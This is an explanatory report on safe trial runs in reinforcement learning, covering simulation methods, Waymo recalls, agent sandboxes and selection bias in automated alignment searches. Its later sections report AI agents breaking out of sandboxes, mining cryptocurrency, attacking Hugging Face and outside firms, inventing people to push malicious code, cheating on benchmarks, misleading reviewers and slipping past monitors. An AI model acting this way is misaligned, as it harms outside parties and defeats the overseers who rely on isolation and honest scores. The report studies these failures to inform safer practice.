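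With policies from a competing method, RAMU, the robot followed its commands in only 12% of the trials and fell in the rest. If the team tested five policies ten times each, the real robot fell 44 times, always with policies that had finished training. RAMU ran with its default settings, so better tuning might have helped. SPiDR had no falls, but by the $3/n$ rule, 50 independent trials without a fall are compatible with a fall rate of up to 6%.

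SPiDR's guarantee requires the penalty to be at least as large as the effect of the true gap. Disagreement between simulated worlds is only an indirect measure of that effect. If none of the worlds contains a wet floor, their predictions of what happens there will all match, and the penalty will be close to zero.

### A critic that learns from failures

Engineers can also use a protected setting to train a model that recognizes danger, then keep that model for the real task. Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020) do this in *Learning to be Safe* with a safety critic, a network that estimates how likely an action is to lead to a failure. In the pre-training phase of their method, SQRL, the agent practises an easier task where failures are tolerable, and the critic learns from those failures. In fine-tuning, the agent learns the real task while the critic blocks actions it rates as too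 risky.

For a state $s$ and action $a$, the critic learns to satisfy

$$Q_{\text{safe}}(s,a)=\mathbb{I}(s)+\big(1-\mathbb{I}(s)\big)\,\gamma_{\text{safe}}\,\mathbb{E}\big[Q_{\text{safe}}(s',a')\big],$$

where $\mathbb{I}(s)$ is 1 if $s$ is a failure and 0 otherwise, and $s'$ and $a'$ are the next state and action. The result is a probability of failure in which distant failures count for less. By default, the team used $\gamma_{\text{safe}}=0.7$ and blocked actions with a value above 0.1. A certain failure six steps ahead has a value of $0.7^6\approx0.12$, so the agent may not take the action. A certain failure seven steps ahead has a value of 0.08, and the agent may proceed. If there is still a way out at that point, the critic can block the dangerous action one step later.

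The team tried the method on three simulated tasks. One agent had to reach a goal near two lava pits, a four-legged robot called Minitaur had to run at 0.4 metres per second after practising at 0.3, and a robot hand had to turn a cube further than it had in practice. Readers can compare the size of the two phases using the published settings. The episode counts are minimums, since a failure ends an episode early.

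| Task | Pre-training steps | Episodes | Fine-tuning steps | Episodes | Failure rate in fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lava pits | 50,000 | 1,667 | 500,000 | 16,667 | 1% |
| Minitaur | 500,000 | 1,000 | 500,000 | 1,000 | about 5% |
| Cube | 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 500,000 | 5,000 | lowest of all methods |

If the rates are shares of episodes, the first agent fell about 167 times in fine-tuning and the Minitaur about 50 times. On the Minitaur task, an ordinary learner without the critic fell about three times as often, or roughly 150 times.

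These headline figures leave out pre-training, when the critic learned to recognize failures. Srinivasan and colleagues show the failure rates for that phase only as curves. The method needs those failures, and it picks actions just below the risk limit so that the critic learns where the boundary lies. If the Minitaur fell in 30% of its 1,000 pre-training episodes, that would add 300 falls. The whole project would then have 350 falls in 2,000 episodes, or 17.5% instead of 5%.

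Leaving out pre-training is fair when all the methods being compared had it. The ordinary learner had the same amount of practice, and according to the paper, training with the critic made even pre-training safer. The critic's advantage of about 100 falls therefore doesn't come from leaving out pre-training failures. Leaving out simulated falls is also fair when the question is how many times a real robot fell, as long as the report makes clear where the practice took place.

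It would be misleading if the practice did real damage. The team suggests that pre-training could use a simulator, a slow-moving robot, a human supervisor, or records of past accidents. A slow robot may do little damage when it falls, but the falls are still real. Using one critic for many tasks can spread the pre-training falls across them. With the assumed 300 falls in pre-training and 50 for each new task, the overall rate would drop to about 7% over ten tasks.

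The discount and the risk limit depend on the task. The team tuned them during pre-training, before fine-tuning began, because trying out values on the real task would be unsafe.

The theory behind SQRL guarantees safety in fine-tuning if the critic is accurate and its training data covers every state and action the agent will encounter. The team tested some departures from these conditions, such as 25% more friction under the robot's feet, but only in simulation. On a real floor, the critic could be wrong, like any network trained in a simulator, because the simulator doesn't exactly match the real world.

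### Starting from a cautious policy

Another approach keeps a cautious policy from the simulator as a fallback. In *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, Wendl, As and colleagues (2026) call such a policy a prior and use it to protect an agent that learns on the real machine. Their method, SOOPER, lets the new policy act as long as the agent could still switch to the prior and stay within its safety budget. At step $t$, it checks whether

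$$\underbrace{\sum_{k=0}^{t-1}\gamma^k c(s_k,a_k)}_{\text{cost so far}}+\ \gamma^t\,Q_c(s_t,a_t)\ <\ d .$$

$Q_c$ is a pessimistic estimate of the cost of taking the proposed action and then following the prior, and $d$ is the budget. Suppose the budget is 25 and the agent has already used 15. If we ignore the discount, the agent may take an action with an estimated future cost of 8, but the program hands control to the prior if the estimate is 12.

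The agent does its riskier exploration inside a model that it learns from real data. In this model, an episode ends whenever the prior would have taken over, and the agent receives only the reward the prior could have earned from there. This rewards the agent for finding a route that is better than the prior's and safe enough to complete.

The prior can come from a simulator or from recorded data. Wendl and colleagues assume that the prior already meets the safety limit on the real machine, and prove that, with high probability, the expected cost then stays within the budget in every episode. The proof also assumes a known upper limit on the complexity of the machine's dynamics, and Fiedler and colleagues found no way to derive this kind of number from what engineers usually know. In practice, Wendl and colleagues train several neural networks to predict what the machine will do and treat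 their disagreement as a measure of uncertainty.

In simulated tests with a deliberate mismatch between the practice world and the final one, SOOPER stayed within the budget on all five tasks, using priors trained with SPiDR. On a real race car that had to drive around three tyres, the average cost over five runs stayed within the budget throughout learning, and the reward rose to about twice the prior's. The cost of a collision depends on the car's energy at impact, so a run within the budget may still include light contact with a tyre.

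In a second experiment on the car, the prior came from about ten minutes of real driving. The team collected this data with a policy trained in simulation, before SOOPER was protecting the car. The whole-project count should include any collisions from those ten minutes and any caused by priors that turned out not to be safe enough. SOOPER makes learning safer, but only after someone has found a safe prior by other means.

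### Billions of simulated miles

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, uses simulation on a far larger scale. Waymo (2026) reported in February that its system had driven nearly 200 million miles on real roads without a human driver, and billions of miles in simulation. According to Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025), the company uses simulation for both training and testing.

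Axios' *Robotaxis are learning to drive in an AI-simulated world* (2026) reports that, according to the company's research, its robotaxis had a tenth as many crashes with serious injuries over 127 million miles on real roads as human drivers would have had. If simulation contributed to that record, it prevented far more harm than any simulated crash could cause.

But some failures still happened on public roads. In the autumn of 2025, Waymo's cars sometimes stopped for a school bus with flashing red lights and then drove on. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a filing with the US vehicle safety regulator, lists 12 citations between 25 September and 14 November. The software gave too much weight to keeping out of other vehicles' way. Waymo finished updating the affected cars on 17 November.

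Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the school district in Austin, Texas, counted five more incidents that month after the company said it had updated the software. The NTSB, the federal accident investigator, is examining others from January 2026. In November 2026, the regulator began investigating whether the update had worked. According to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*, most of the reported incidents came after the update was complete, though Waymo's recall filing mentions no collisions.

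Roadworks caused a similar problem. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes 13 cases in April and May 2026 of cars driving into closed freeway construction zones. The cars had failed to recognize the zones or had prioritized avoiding other hazards. Waymo restricted freeway driving, changed the software in all 3,871 affected vehicles, and began returning to freeways in late June. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the company recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles in November, again partly because cars had entered closed freeway lanes.

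Seven of the 13 construction-zone cases happened on a single day in the San Francisco Bay Area. The $3/n$ bound assumes that episodes are independent, but cars with the same software tend to make the same mistake in the same situation. A million miles on familiar roads may also provide very little evidence about a new arrangement of traffic cones.

A simulator that is realistic on average does not remove this difficulty. Waabi, another self-driving company, told Axios that its simulator scored 99.7% for realism, based on how closely a vehicle's driving in simulation matches its driving on the road. The remaining 0.3% could be harmless differences in steering, or it could include the rare situations that matter most for safety.

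Waymo's response to flooded roads shows how a company can limit real failures while it works on a fix. According to NHTSA (2026), Waymo used weather controls and map changes to keep its cars out of conditions where they were likely to encounter a flooded, higher-speed road. A restriction like this requires a way to tell when and where deep water is likely, but not an accurate simulation of it.

### Practice worlds for language models

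Language-model agents can also practise in simulated worlds, such as imitation websites where a mistaken purchase costs nothing. In *WebShop* (2022), Yao, Chen and colleagues built an online shop with 1.18 million real products and trained agents to buy items that matched written instructions. The best agent succeeded in 29% of tasks, compared with 59% for human experts, though today's agents are far more capable. The team then tried agents on amazon.com and ebay.com and found that some of the skill carried over, which shows that practice on an imitation site can help on a real one.

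A more recent paper, *Agentic RSR* (2026), tests an agent that controls a robot. The agent practises in a simulated reconstruction of the robot's surroundings and keeps the techniques that worked for use on hardware. It completed 10 of 18 tasks in simulation, and 8 of those 10 also succeeded on the real robot. Testing only in simulation would not have revealed that the other two failed on hardware.

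Simulations for agents that work on computers can differ from reality too. An imitation shop may lack the pop-up windows, changed layouts and fraudulent sellers of a real one, and an agent can learn to click through every confirmation page because no order there is real. Simulation also prevents real harm only if it is closed off, since an agent with a working internet connection may be able to act outside it.

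## Trial runs of language models that can reach real systems

Unlike a simulated robot, a language-model agent can affect real systems during a trial run, because a real computer runs its commands on a real network even when the task is invented. Developers put each copy of the agent in a sandbox, which in many trial runs is the only barrier between the agent and other people's computers. If the sandbox has a gap, the agent can harm people outside the project. In 2026, several developers and a government institute reported that this had happened.

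### Three steps, millions of times a day

Developers train these agents by reinforcement learning, in a loop of three steps:

1. The current model receives a task, such as repairing a program, in a fresh sandbox. It issues commands and reads the results until it finishes or runs out of time.
2. A program scores the attempt, for example by running tests on the repaired code.
3. The training algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely, and the updated model starts on new tasks.

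An evaluation uses the first two steps and leaves out the third, so it measures the model without changing it.

*DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes the sandboxes in which the Chinese company DeepSeek trains and tests its models. One unit of about 160 machines runs some 3 million sandboxes a day, with about 380,000 open at the busiest times. Containers, one common type of sandbox, share the machine's kernel, the core of its operating system, and a machine can hold up to 3,200 of them. Small virtual machines have their own kernels and isolate agents better, but a machine holds at most 800 of them.

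At this scale, very rare failures become routine. If one sandbox in a million lets an agent out, the chance of at least one escape on a given day is

$$1-(1-10^{-6})^{3{,}000{,}000}\approx 95\%.$$

This calculation treats the runs as independent, but runs on shared infrastructure may not be, because one agent can leave behind something that helps the next.

### Borrowed answers and crashed machines

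DeepSeek's agents sometimes passed a task without solving it, by searching the platform's files for leftover answers and the network for existing versions of the software they were supposed to write. Huang and colleagues conclude that checking the final output cannot reliably show whether an agent solved the task as intended. Training reinforces any shortcut the check misses. After DeepSeek restricted access to some files, one agent's attempt to get around the restriction damaged the file system and forced it to shut down.

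Other failures involved no cheating. One agent ran an ordinary file search across a whole system and triggered a bug that crashed the kernel. Another agent had to attack a separate practice machine, but ran the commands in its own container and crashed the kernel there. Containers on the same machine share a kernel, so such a crash can stop other tasks. If engineers don't notice the cause, the affected agents may receive low scores for failures they didn't cause.

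DeepSeek now limits which files and network services each agent can use. Huang and colleagues say these controls address only part of the problem and are not a general defence against destructive actions such as crashing a kernel. Their experiments measure the platform's speed and resource use, but not how well the controls prevent misbehaviour.

### A firewall alert during training

*Let It Flow* (2025), an Alibaba-affiliated team's report on a coding agent called ROME, describes a failure that reached beyond the sandbox. Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of security violations from the team's training servers. Some were attempts to reach internal systems, and others were traffic that resembled cryptocurrency mining. The team first suspected a configuration error or an outside intruder. But the violations recurred over several runs, and they coincided with episodes in which the agent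 was using tools and running code.

In one case, the agent opened an unauthorized connection to an outside machine. It also diverted graphics processors from training to mine cryptocurrency. The logs showed that the agent had started these actions itself. Its tasks neither included nor required them.

All of this happened during reinforcement learning, and the team learned of it from security monitoring rather than training curves. A reward for completing tasks may stay the same when an agent also misuses the machine.

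The team calls the behaviour an instrumental side effect of tool use under reinforcement learning, but does not show that mining helped the agent earn reward. The agent could also have been repeating patterns from its earlier training data. The team reports only "several runs", without the number of episodes or the processor time lost, so the case cannot add an exact number to a failure count. In response, the team created training tasks with hidden security traps, along with examples of how to complete them safely.

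### From a training run to Hugging Face

OpenAI's best-known incident began in training and caused damage outside the company during evaluation. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that in May and June the company started reinforcement learning runs for several research models it did not intend to release. These models were close to what this report calls trial learners. One of them later drove most of the attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data.

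According to OpenAI's technical report, the first sign came on 8 May, when an agent in training tried and failed to get internet access. Its task depended on files it could not reach. Within days, agents that should have worked separately were leaving notes for one another on a shared internal service. By 26 May, some had reached the internet.

Staff missed several chances to stop this. One internal team saw some of the activity in late May, but the leaders who handled the later security response did not understand its significance. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert about agents in a cybersecurity evaluation. The staff on call traced the activity to the evaluation and said it could continue. On 4 July, the agents' heavy use brought down the shared service. OpenAI took it offline, added protections and resumed cybersecurity evaluations on 7 July.

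The next day, agents reached the internet again. They were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit flaws in software, and they looked for solutions online. Between 11 and 13 July, they broke into Hugging Face. They ran code on 41 production servers, obtained credentials and a limited amount of internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. Agents also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters.

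Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its models were responsible. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on 19 July, eight days after the break-in began and 54 days after agents in training had first reached the internet without permission. It linked the activity to the attack the next day. OpenAI reports no effect on its customers' data.

Training may have made the attack more likely. OpenAI reviewed a training run that contributed to the research model and found that agents had increasingly searched for hidden files and tested the limits of their tools. Training then reinforced this behaviour. Unauthorized communication between agents also became more common, which OpenAI believes grew out of exercises where agents were allowed to work together.

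The choice of tasks also contributed. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their shared messages. Most of the agents already had the right answer through cheating, but they kept going because they believed the scoring program would also check how they had found it. OpenAI's version did not check this, so the attack on Hugging Face did not raise their scores.

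OpenAI had run the models without the safeguards that protect its public products in order to measure their full abilities. Turchetta and colleagues similarly removed the interventions when they scored their students. In a later test, OpenAI found that its standard ChatGPT setup could reduce attempts to compromise infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. It also estimates that its current monitoring of the models' written reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. That estimate may be optimistic, because OpenAI used the incident to improve its monitors.

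OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company responded by pausing reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In August its largest planned run was still on hold. OpenAI now monitors all training and evaluation with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model involved in the attack. Staff are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false. Monitoring adds roughly 20% to the cost of running the agents it covers, and the compute account should include this as part of the cost of protecting trial learners.

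Redwood Research (2026) investigated these events with METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, but only for the period from 26 June to 13 July. The investigation did not cover the earlier training incidents, so the public account of how the behaviour began comes from OpenAI alone.

### Tests with an open connection

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own evaluation runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that in six of those runs, Claude models broke into the systems of three outside organizations.

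Fortune (2026) reported that the models "broke out" of an isolated environment. According to Anthropic, the internet connection was already open. Anthropic and Irregular, the company that supplied the test environment, had misunderstood each other about internet access, which the models were told they did not have.

One of the models obtained a company's credentials and access to a database with several hundred rows of production data, and Anthropic later added that it had deleted records. Another published a malicious software package that was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. The model then used credentials from one of those systems to get into a security company's infrastructure. A third broke into a company's application but stopped when it concluded that the target was real. The two organizations that Anthropic had reached by the end of July had not noticed the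 attacks.

In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, in records that its first search had missed. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts, including some from reinforcement learning, and found no other case of similar severity. This is evidence, but not proof, that nothing comparable happened in Anthropic's training, since software did most of the screening and an earlier automated search had missed a case.

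A similar accident happened with OpenAI's models at Irregular. OpenAI (2026) reports that one of them attacked a real website whose address matched the name of a fictional target. This test, too, was connected to the internet by mistake.

The *Incident Report* from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, describes 122 runs of a cybersecurity exercise with seven models. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access so that they could download tools. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorized actions aimed at real people and organizations. This happened in nine of the 43 runs with Anthropic's Mythos 5 and one of the 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol.

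In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented people to press for its approval. A human maintainer rejected the code. AISI found that no real-world harm resulted, but says that in several cases only human vigilance prevented it.

Press reports often describe all these cases as escapes. For example, Faisal (2026) writes in *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* that agents from both companies escaped their test environments. The developers' accounts differ in the stage of the project and the state of the connection.

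| Case | Stage | Internet access | Time before the developer or tester recognized it |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | Training | Outside the intended limits | Not reported |
| OpenAI's research models, May | Training | Blocked in many of the runs | Partly noticed in May, understood after 19 July |
| Attack on Hugging Face | Evaluation | Blocked | About eight days |
| Anthropic's four incidents | Evaluation | Open by mistake | Up to about seven months |
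| OpenAI's model at Irregular | Evaluation | Open by mistake | Not reported |
| AISI's exercise | Evaluation | Open on purpose | Up to three days |

A count of failures across the whole project should also include the evaluation incidents. They are harder to count than crashes in Lunar Lander, which the simulator records, because someone has to find each one. The total also depends on the unit, since AISI's case can be counted as one incident, ten runs or 19 actions.

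### Misconfigured tests or a growing risk

One reading is that the tests were badly set up. Anthropic and Irregular left a connection open, AISI did not tell the agents how they could use the internet, and some tasks had no permitted solution. All three organizations had also turned off safeguards that ordinary users' models have. On this view, better isolation, clearer instructions and live monitoring would prevent most of the harm. In July, Anthropic called its cases "closer to a harness and operational failure" (the harness is the software around the model).

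Anthropic revised this judgement after further experiments. It restarted Mythos 5 from points in the original run and added evidence that the systems were real. The model kept attacking until the evidence was unambiguous. The research model that had stopped by itself continued its attack in most of the reruns, so it may have stopped the first time by chance. Anthropic now attributes the incidents partly to faults in the models, which interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing and accepted harm to others to finish a task.

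Flawed training may encourage models to break out of their sandboxes and attack other systems. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a month in spring when the company froze changes to its reinforcement learning tasks and flagged more than 10% of them for problems, including tasks that were broken or easy to cheat on. Researchers trained a model on 80 such tasks to see how they would affect it. In tests, it tended to break out of its sandbox and attack other systems. The same model before this training and several public Claude models did not misbehave to the same degree.

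That experiment was also a safer kind of trial run, because another language model simulated the results of all the tested model's actions. The drawback is that a model may act differently when it suspects the results aren't real.

The other reading is that the risk grows as models become more capable. The expected number of break-ins is roughly

$$N\times p_{\text{gap}}\times p_{\text{use}},$$

where $N$ is the number of runs, $p_{\text{gap}}$ is the chance that an agent has or finds a way out, and $p_{\text{use}}$ is the chance that it then attacks something outside. Better configuration lowers $p_{\text{gap}}$, but a more capable agent can raise it again by finding flaws that nobody knew about. OpenAI had tested its sandbox before the agents got past it.

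Better training can lower $p_{\text{use}}$. In Anthropic's simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. Tripling the number of runs would cancel this 2.7-fold improvement. Anthropic is cautious about the result because the models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated.

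The two readings are compatible. A weak agent accidentally given internet access does little with it, so the same mistake becomes more harmful as agents improve. AISI says it had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and did not reconsider quickly enough.

Monitoring also has limits. Anthropic found that one of its newer monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated. Anthropic's live blocking monitors, however, reliably caught such behaviour in tests.

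A wider tally would help show whether the problem is growing. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers acted against users' intentions, left test environments or faked results. METR wants companies to track such cases systematically. Companies would also have to publish the number of runs for anyone to calculate how often these cases occur.

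### What the law counts

Laws on advanced AI use training compute to decide which models are subject to the strictest rules. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than $10^{25}$ operations. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier models, sets its threshold at $10^{26}$. Suppose a company makes fifty trial runs of $2\times10^{24}$ operations each and a final run of $8\times10^{24}$. The final run is below both thresholds, but the project's total of $1.08\times10^{26}$ is above both.

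SB 53 counts the compute used in a model's original training run and in any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes. This is like counting only the winning network's history in population-based training, so the fifty discarded runs appear to be excluded.

The AI Act's introductory text is broader, counting activities intended to improve the model's capabilities before deployment, such as pre-training, generating synthetic data and fine-tuning. If a discarded model produced training data for the final one, the computation used to generate that data would seem to count. A run that only helped engineers choose a learning rate is harder to classify, because it improved the final model without contributing any computation to it. How such runs are classified affects large sums, since final runs accounted for less than a tenth of OpenAI's estimated spending on research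 compute in 2024.

California's SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days, including those involving unreleased frontier models. But a loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls can also count, if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. The 2026 accounts describe no injuries, so a duty to report would more likely come from the deception rule, though lawyers could argue over whether an agent that evades a sandbox has deceived anyone.

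The AI Act requires providers of systemic-risk models to report serious incidents, including serious harm to health or property. But it excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, except for testing in real-world conditions. In *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, Constantin (2026) reports that lawyers disagree about whether the Act applies to the summer's incidents. Some argue that the research exemption covers them.

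The exemption arguably covers these tests because they took place inside a developer's project and, in OpenAI's case, mainly involved a model it never meant to release. The argument against exempting them is that the agents acted on real companies' systems, which is the kind of harm that isolating a test should prevent. The exception for real-world testing does not clearly settle the matter, because the Act defines such testing as a trial of an AI system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory, and nobody intended these agents to attack Hugging Face.

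The European Commission's AI Office found the voluntary disclosures of OpenAI and Anthropic insufficient and sent both companies formal requests for information, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarizes a Euronews report. The requests covered security, outside evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models.

On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the AI Office was preparing formal cases against both companies. Faisal writes that the cases could open in December, though the decision may slip into January, and that fines could reach 15 million euros or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Two days later, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the Commission was still assessing the companies' answers.

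## Choosing the best of many trained models

Even if every sandbox works and no trial learner harms anyone, the training process a company chooses may be less safe than its trial results suggest. Because of selection bias, the process that scores best in the outer search usually owes part of its score to luck, which won't carry over to the final learner.

### How much of the winning score is luck

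Write the score of method $j$ as $s_j=q_j+\varepsilon_j$, where $q_j$ is how good the method really is and $\varepsilon_j$ is noise from random seeds and the choice of test questions. Suppose a team tries 150 methods that are all equally good, and the noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. The team keeps the method with the highest score, and on average that score is too high by

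$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{j\le 150}\varepsilon_j\Big]\approx 2.6\,\sigma .$$

If every method has a true score of 40 points and the noise has a standard deviation of 3, the highest-scoring method will score about 48. The overestimate grows slowly with the number of methods tested, from 1.5 standard deviations for 10 methods to 2.2 for 50 and 3.2 for 1,000. A chart of the best score so far would rise even though all the methods are equally good.

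Real methods differ in quality, so part of the winner's lead is usually genuine. If true quality also has a standard deviation of 3 points, the best-scoring of 150 methods will have a published lead of about 11 points over the average, and about half of that lead is real.

The same thing happens with tests that a model either passes or fails. A model that fails 5% of the time gets through 100 tests without a failure with probability $0.95^{100}\approx0.6\%$. Among 150 such models, the chance that at least one has a clean record is

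$$1-\big(1-0.95^{100}\big)^{150}\approx 59\%.$$

A company that tested all 150 models would therefore probably find one with a clean record, but that model would still fail one time in twenty.

The cheapest remedy is to test the winner again on 100 new cases, which a lucky model has only a 0.6% chance of passing. The company could also allow for the size of the search when it interprets the first test. The $3/n$ bound after $n$ clean tests applies to one model chosen in advance. For the best of $m$ models, the bound on the failure rate is about

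$$\frac{3+\ln m}{n},$$

or 8% instead of 3% when $m=150$ and $n=100$. This bound holds however much the models resemble one another. It fails if the designers adjusted later models after seeing how earlier ones did on the same tests, because those models may suit the tests better than the task.

### Agents that search for safer training methods

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, ran searches of about this size on language models. They chose ten alignment failures, or ways a model departs from what its developers intend. These included deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief) and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals). For each failure, they looked for a training method that would reduce it in an open model with 2 to 7 billion parameters.

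AI agents did the searching. Five copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, called automated alignment researchers or AARs, worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent repeated four steps:

1. It read a shared survey of the literature and the other agents' results, and proposed a training method.
2. It described the method in a short paper before seeing any result, and a monitoring model checked the code.
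3. It trained a fresh copy of the small model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor.
4. A separate program scored the trained model, and the result went to a forum and a leaderboard that all five agents could read.

The trained copies are harmless trial learners, since they only respond to test scenarios. A search produced and scored roughly 150 methods. Choosing a method that takes half an hour to run took about 75 hours of training.

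For each benchmark $b$, the program calculated how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score the method had closed:

$$\text{closed}(b)=\frac{\text{score}_b-\text{baseline}_b}{1-\text{baseline}_b}.$$

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of this quantity over three to five benchmarks. A method that closes 60% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third has an ordinary average of 40% but a geometric mean of zero, so agents had to improve every score to succeed. The program also disqualified any method that clearly reduced the model's performance on tests of knowledge, mathematics or instruction-following.

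For comparison, 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety spent up to eight hours each developing ideas for seven of the ten failures. Chen and colleagues implemented the resulting 30 ideas and trained models on each with three random seeds. The best AAR method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, and the 28 people earned $150 an hour.

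Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct contest, because the people could not revise their ideas after seeing results. They also concede that the AAR figure is biased upwards because it is the best of roughly 150 noisy scores. The human figure has less of this bias. If all the methods were equally good and every training run equally noisy, the best of 150 single runs would be too high by 2.6 standard deviations, compared with about 0.6 for the best of four ideas, each averaged over three seeds.

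### Which safeguards deal with luck

The experiment had many safeguards, but only some of them correct for selection bias.

| Safeguard | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|
| Hidden benchmark that the agents never saw | Luck, and methods that suit only the visible benchmarks |
| Audits of the selected method | Luck, including luck on the hidden benchmark |
| Training a larger model with the same method | Luck in one training run, and methods that suit only one model |
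| Geometric mean of several benchmarks | Improvement on only some benchmarks |
| Code checks and isolation of the hidden data | Cheating |
| Capability tests | Safety gained by making the model less able |

On the hidden benchmark, the leaderboard's top method beat the untrained model for all ten failures. If training had made no difference, it would win all ten only about once in a thousand tries. The improvement measured on the leaderboard is therefore at least partly real.

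The team then used the hidden benchmark to choose among the leading methods, so its scores were no longer an unbiased test of the methods they chose. They tested those methods with Petri, a tool in which one model takes another through difficult scenarios over several turns and a judge scores the behaviour. The chosen methods did better than the untrained model on almost every type of failure and conversation length. They also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. The test on larger models used new training runs, which brought new noise, but it partly reused the hidden benchmark, so any quirk of the benchmark that helped a method get chosen could have helped it again.

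Searching against a single benchmark did not produce results that generalized. Variety in the tests matters as well as secrecy, because new questions of the same kind would correct for luck but would not reveal that a method had learned only that kind of question.

In another experiment, an agent based on Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet received most of its safety training. The agent made more than 50 attempts over about 60 hours. The best one used about 2,400 training examples and scored 65% on Petri, compared with 72% for the released model. This trial was more realistic than those on small models, but the agent was trying to raise the Petri score itself, so Petri was no longer the independent check it had been in the main experiments.

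### Buying more lottery tickets

After the runs, Chen and colleagues had a monitor read all 1,601 of the agents' working records. They excluded the methods from the 39 records (2.4%) in which it found cheating. In 26 cases, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a better score. One agent described this as "a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Ten methods used training data that imitated the format of a benchmark, and eight involved an attempt to mislead the reviewer. Some cases involved more than one of these kinds of cheating.

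The most common cheat was to exploit selection bias deliberately by submitting the same method repeatedly. Submitting a method ten times raises its best score by 1.5 standard deviations on average, even though the method hasn't changed. This was the only kind of cheat that worked, and it worked only once, when a repeated run of an already effective method reached the top three on its leaderboard. Averaging all runs of the same method would remove the incentive to resubmit.

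The 2.4% counts only the cheating the monitor caught. The monitor ran on Claude Opus 4.8, the same model as the agents in the main experiments, so it may have shared some of their blind spots. Chen and colleagues add that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, and that a more determined agent could tamper with the scoring or choose its runs selectively.

### An earlier search with less protection

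Two members of the team had worked on a similar search that appeared in April 2026. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine Claude agents one problem: how to train a strong model when the only teacher is a weaker one. This stands in for people supervising an AI system more capable than they are. The score is the performance gap recovered,

$$\text{PGR}=\frac{\text{student taught by the weak model}-\text{weak model}}{\text{student taught with correct answers}-\text{weak model}}.$$

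If the weak model is right 60% of the time and a student taught with correct answers reaches 80%, a student that reaches 75% with the weak teacher has closed 15 of the 20 points between them, for a PGR of 0.75. Two researchers spent seven days tuning existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23 on a chat dataset. The agents reached 0.97 in five days for about $18,000.

The agents never saw the correct answers, but they could submit predictions as often as they liked and see each score, which let them search for whatever happened to work on that test. Results on other data were more informative. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, while the second-best scored 0.75 on mathematics and made coding performance worse. One of the leading methods had scored 0.78 on the chat data, but when Wen and colleagues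 tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training system, the improvement was half a point, too small to distinguish from noise. They suspect a better way of drawing out the model's preferences might have helped.

The agents also found shortcuts. On mathematics problems, one agent noticed that the most common answer was usually right and ignored the teacher. On coding problems, another ran the code to see whether it worked. The researchers disqualified these entries. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was extreme, at around ten submissions in hundreds of hours of work.

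Chen and colleagues' hidden benchmark is a better defence because the search never used its scores. Both projects still depend on someone choosing a test that resembles the eventual use, and the failure on Sonnet 4 shows how much can be lost between the test and that use.

### Errors that no benchmark reveals

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) argues that handing alignment research to AI agents could lead people to trust a dangerous model, even if no agent is trying to deceive them. It focuses on tasks that have no clear standard of success and on which human judgement is systematically wrong, such as deciding what a test result implies about a model in use, or combining many results into an overall estimate of risk.

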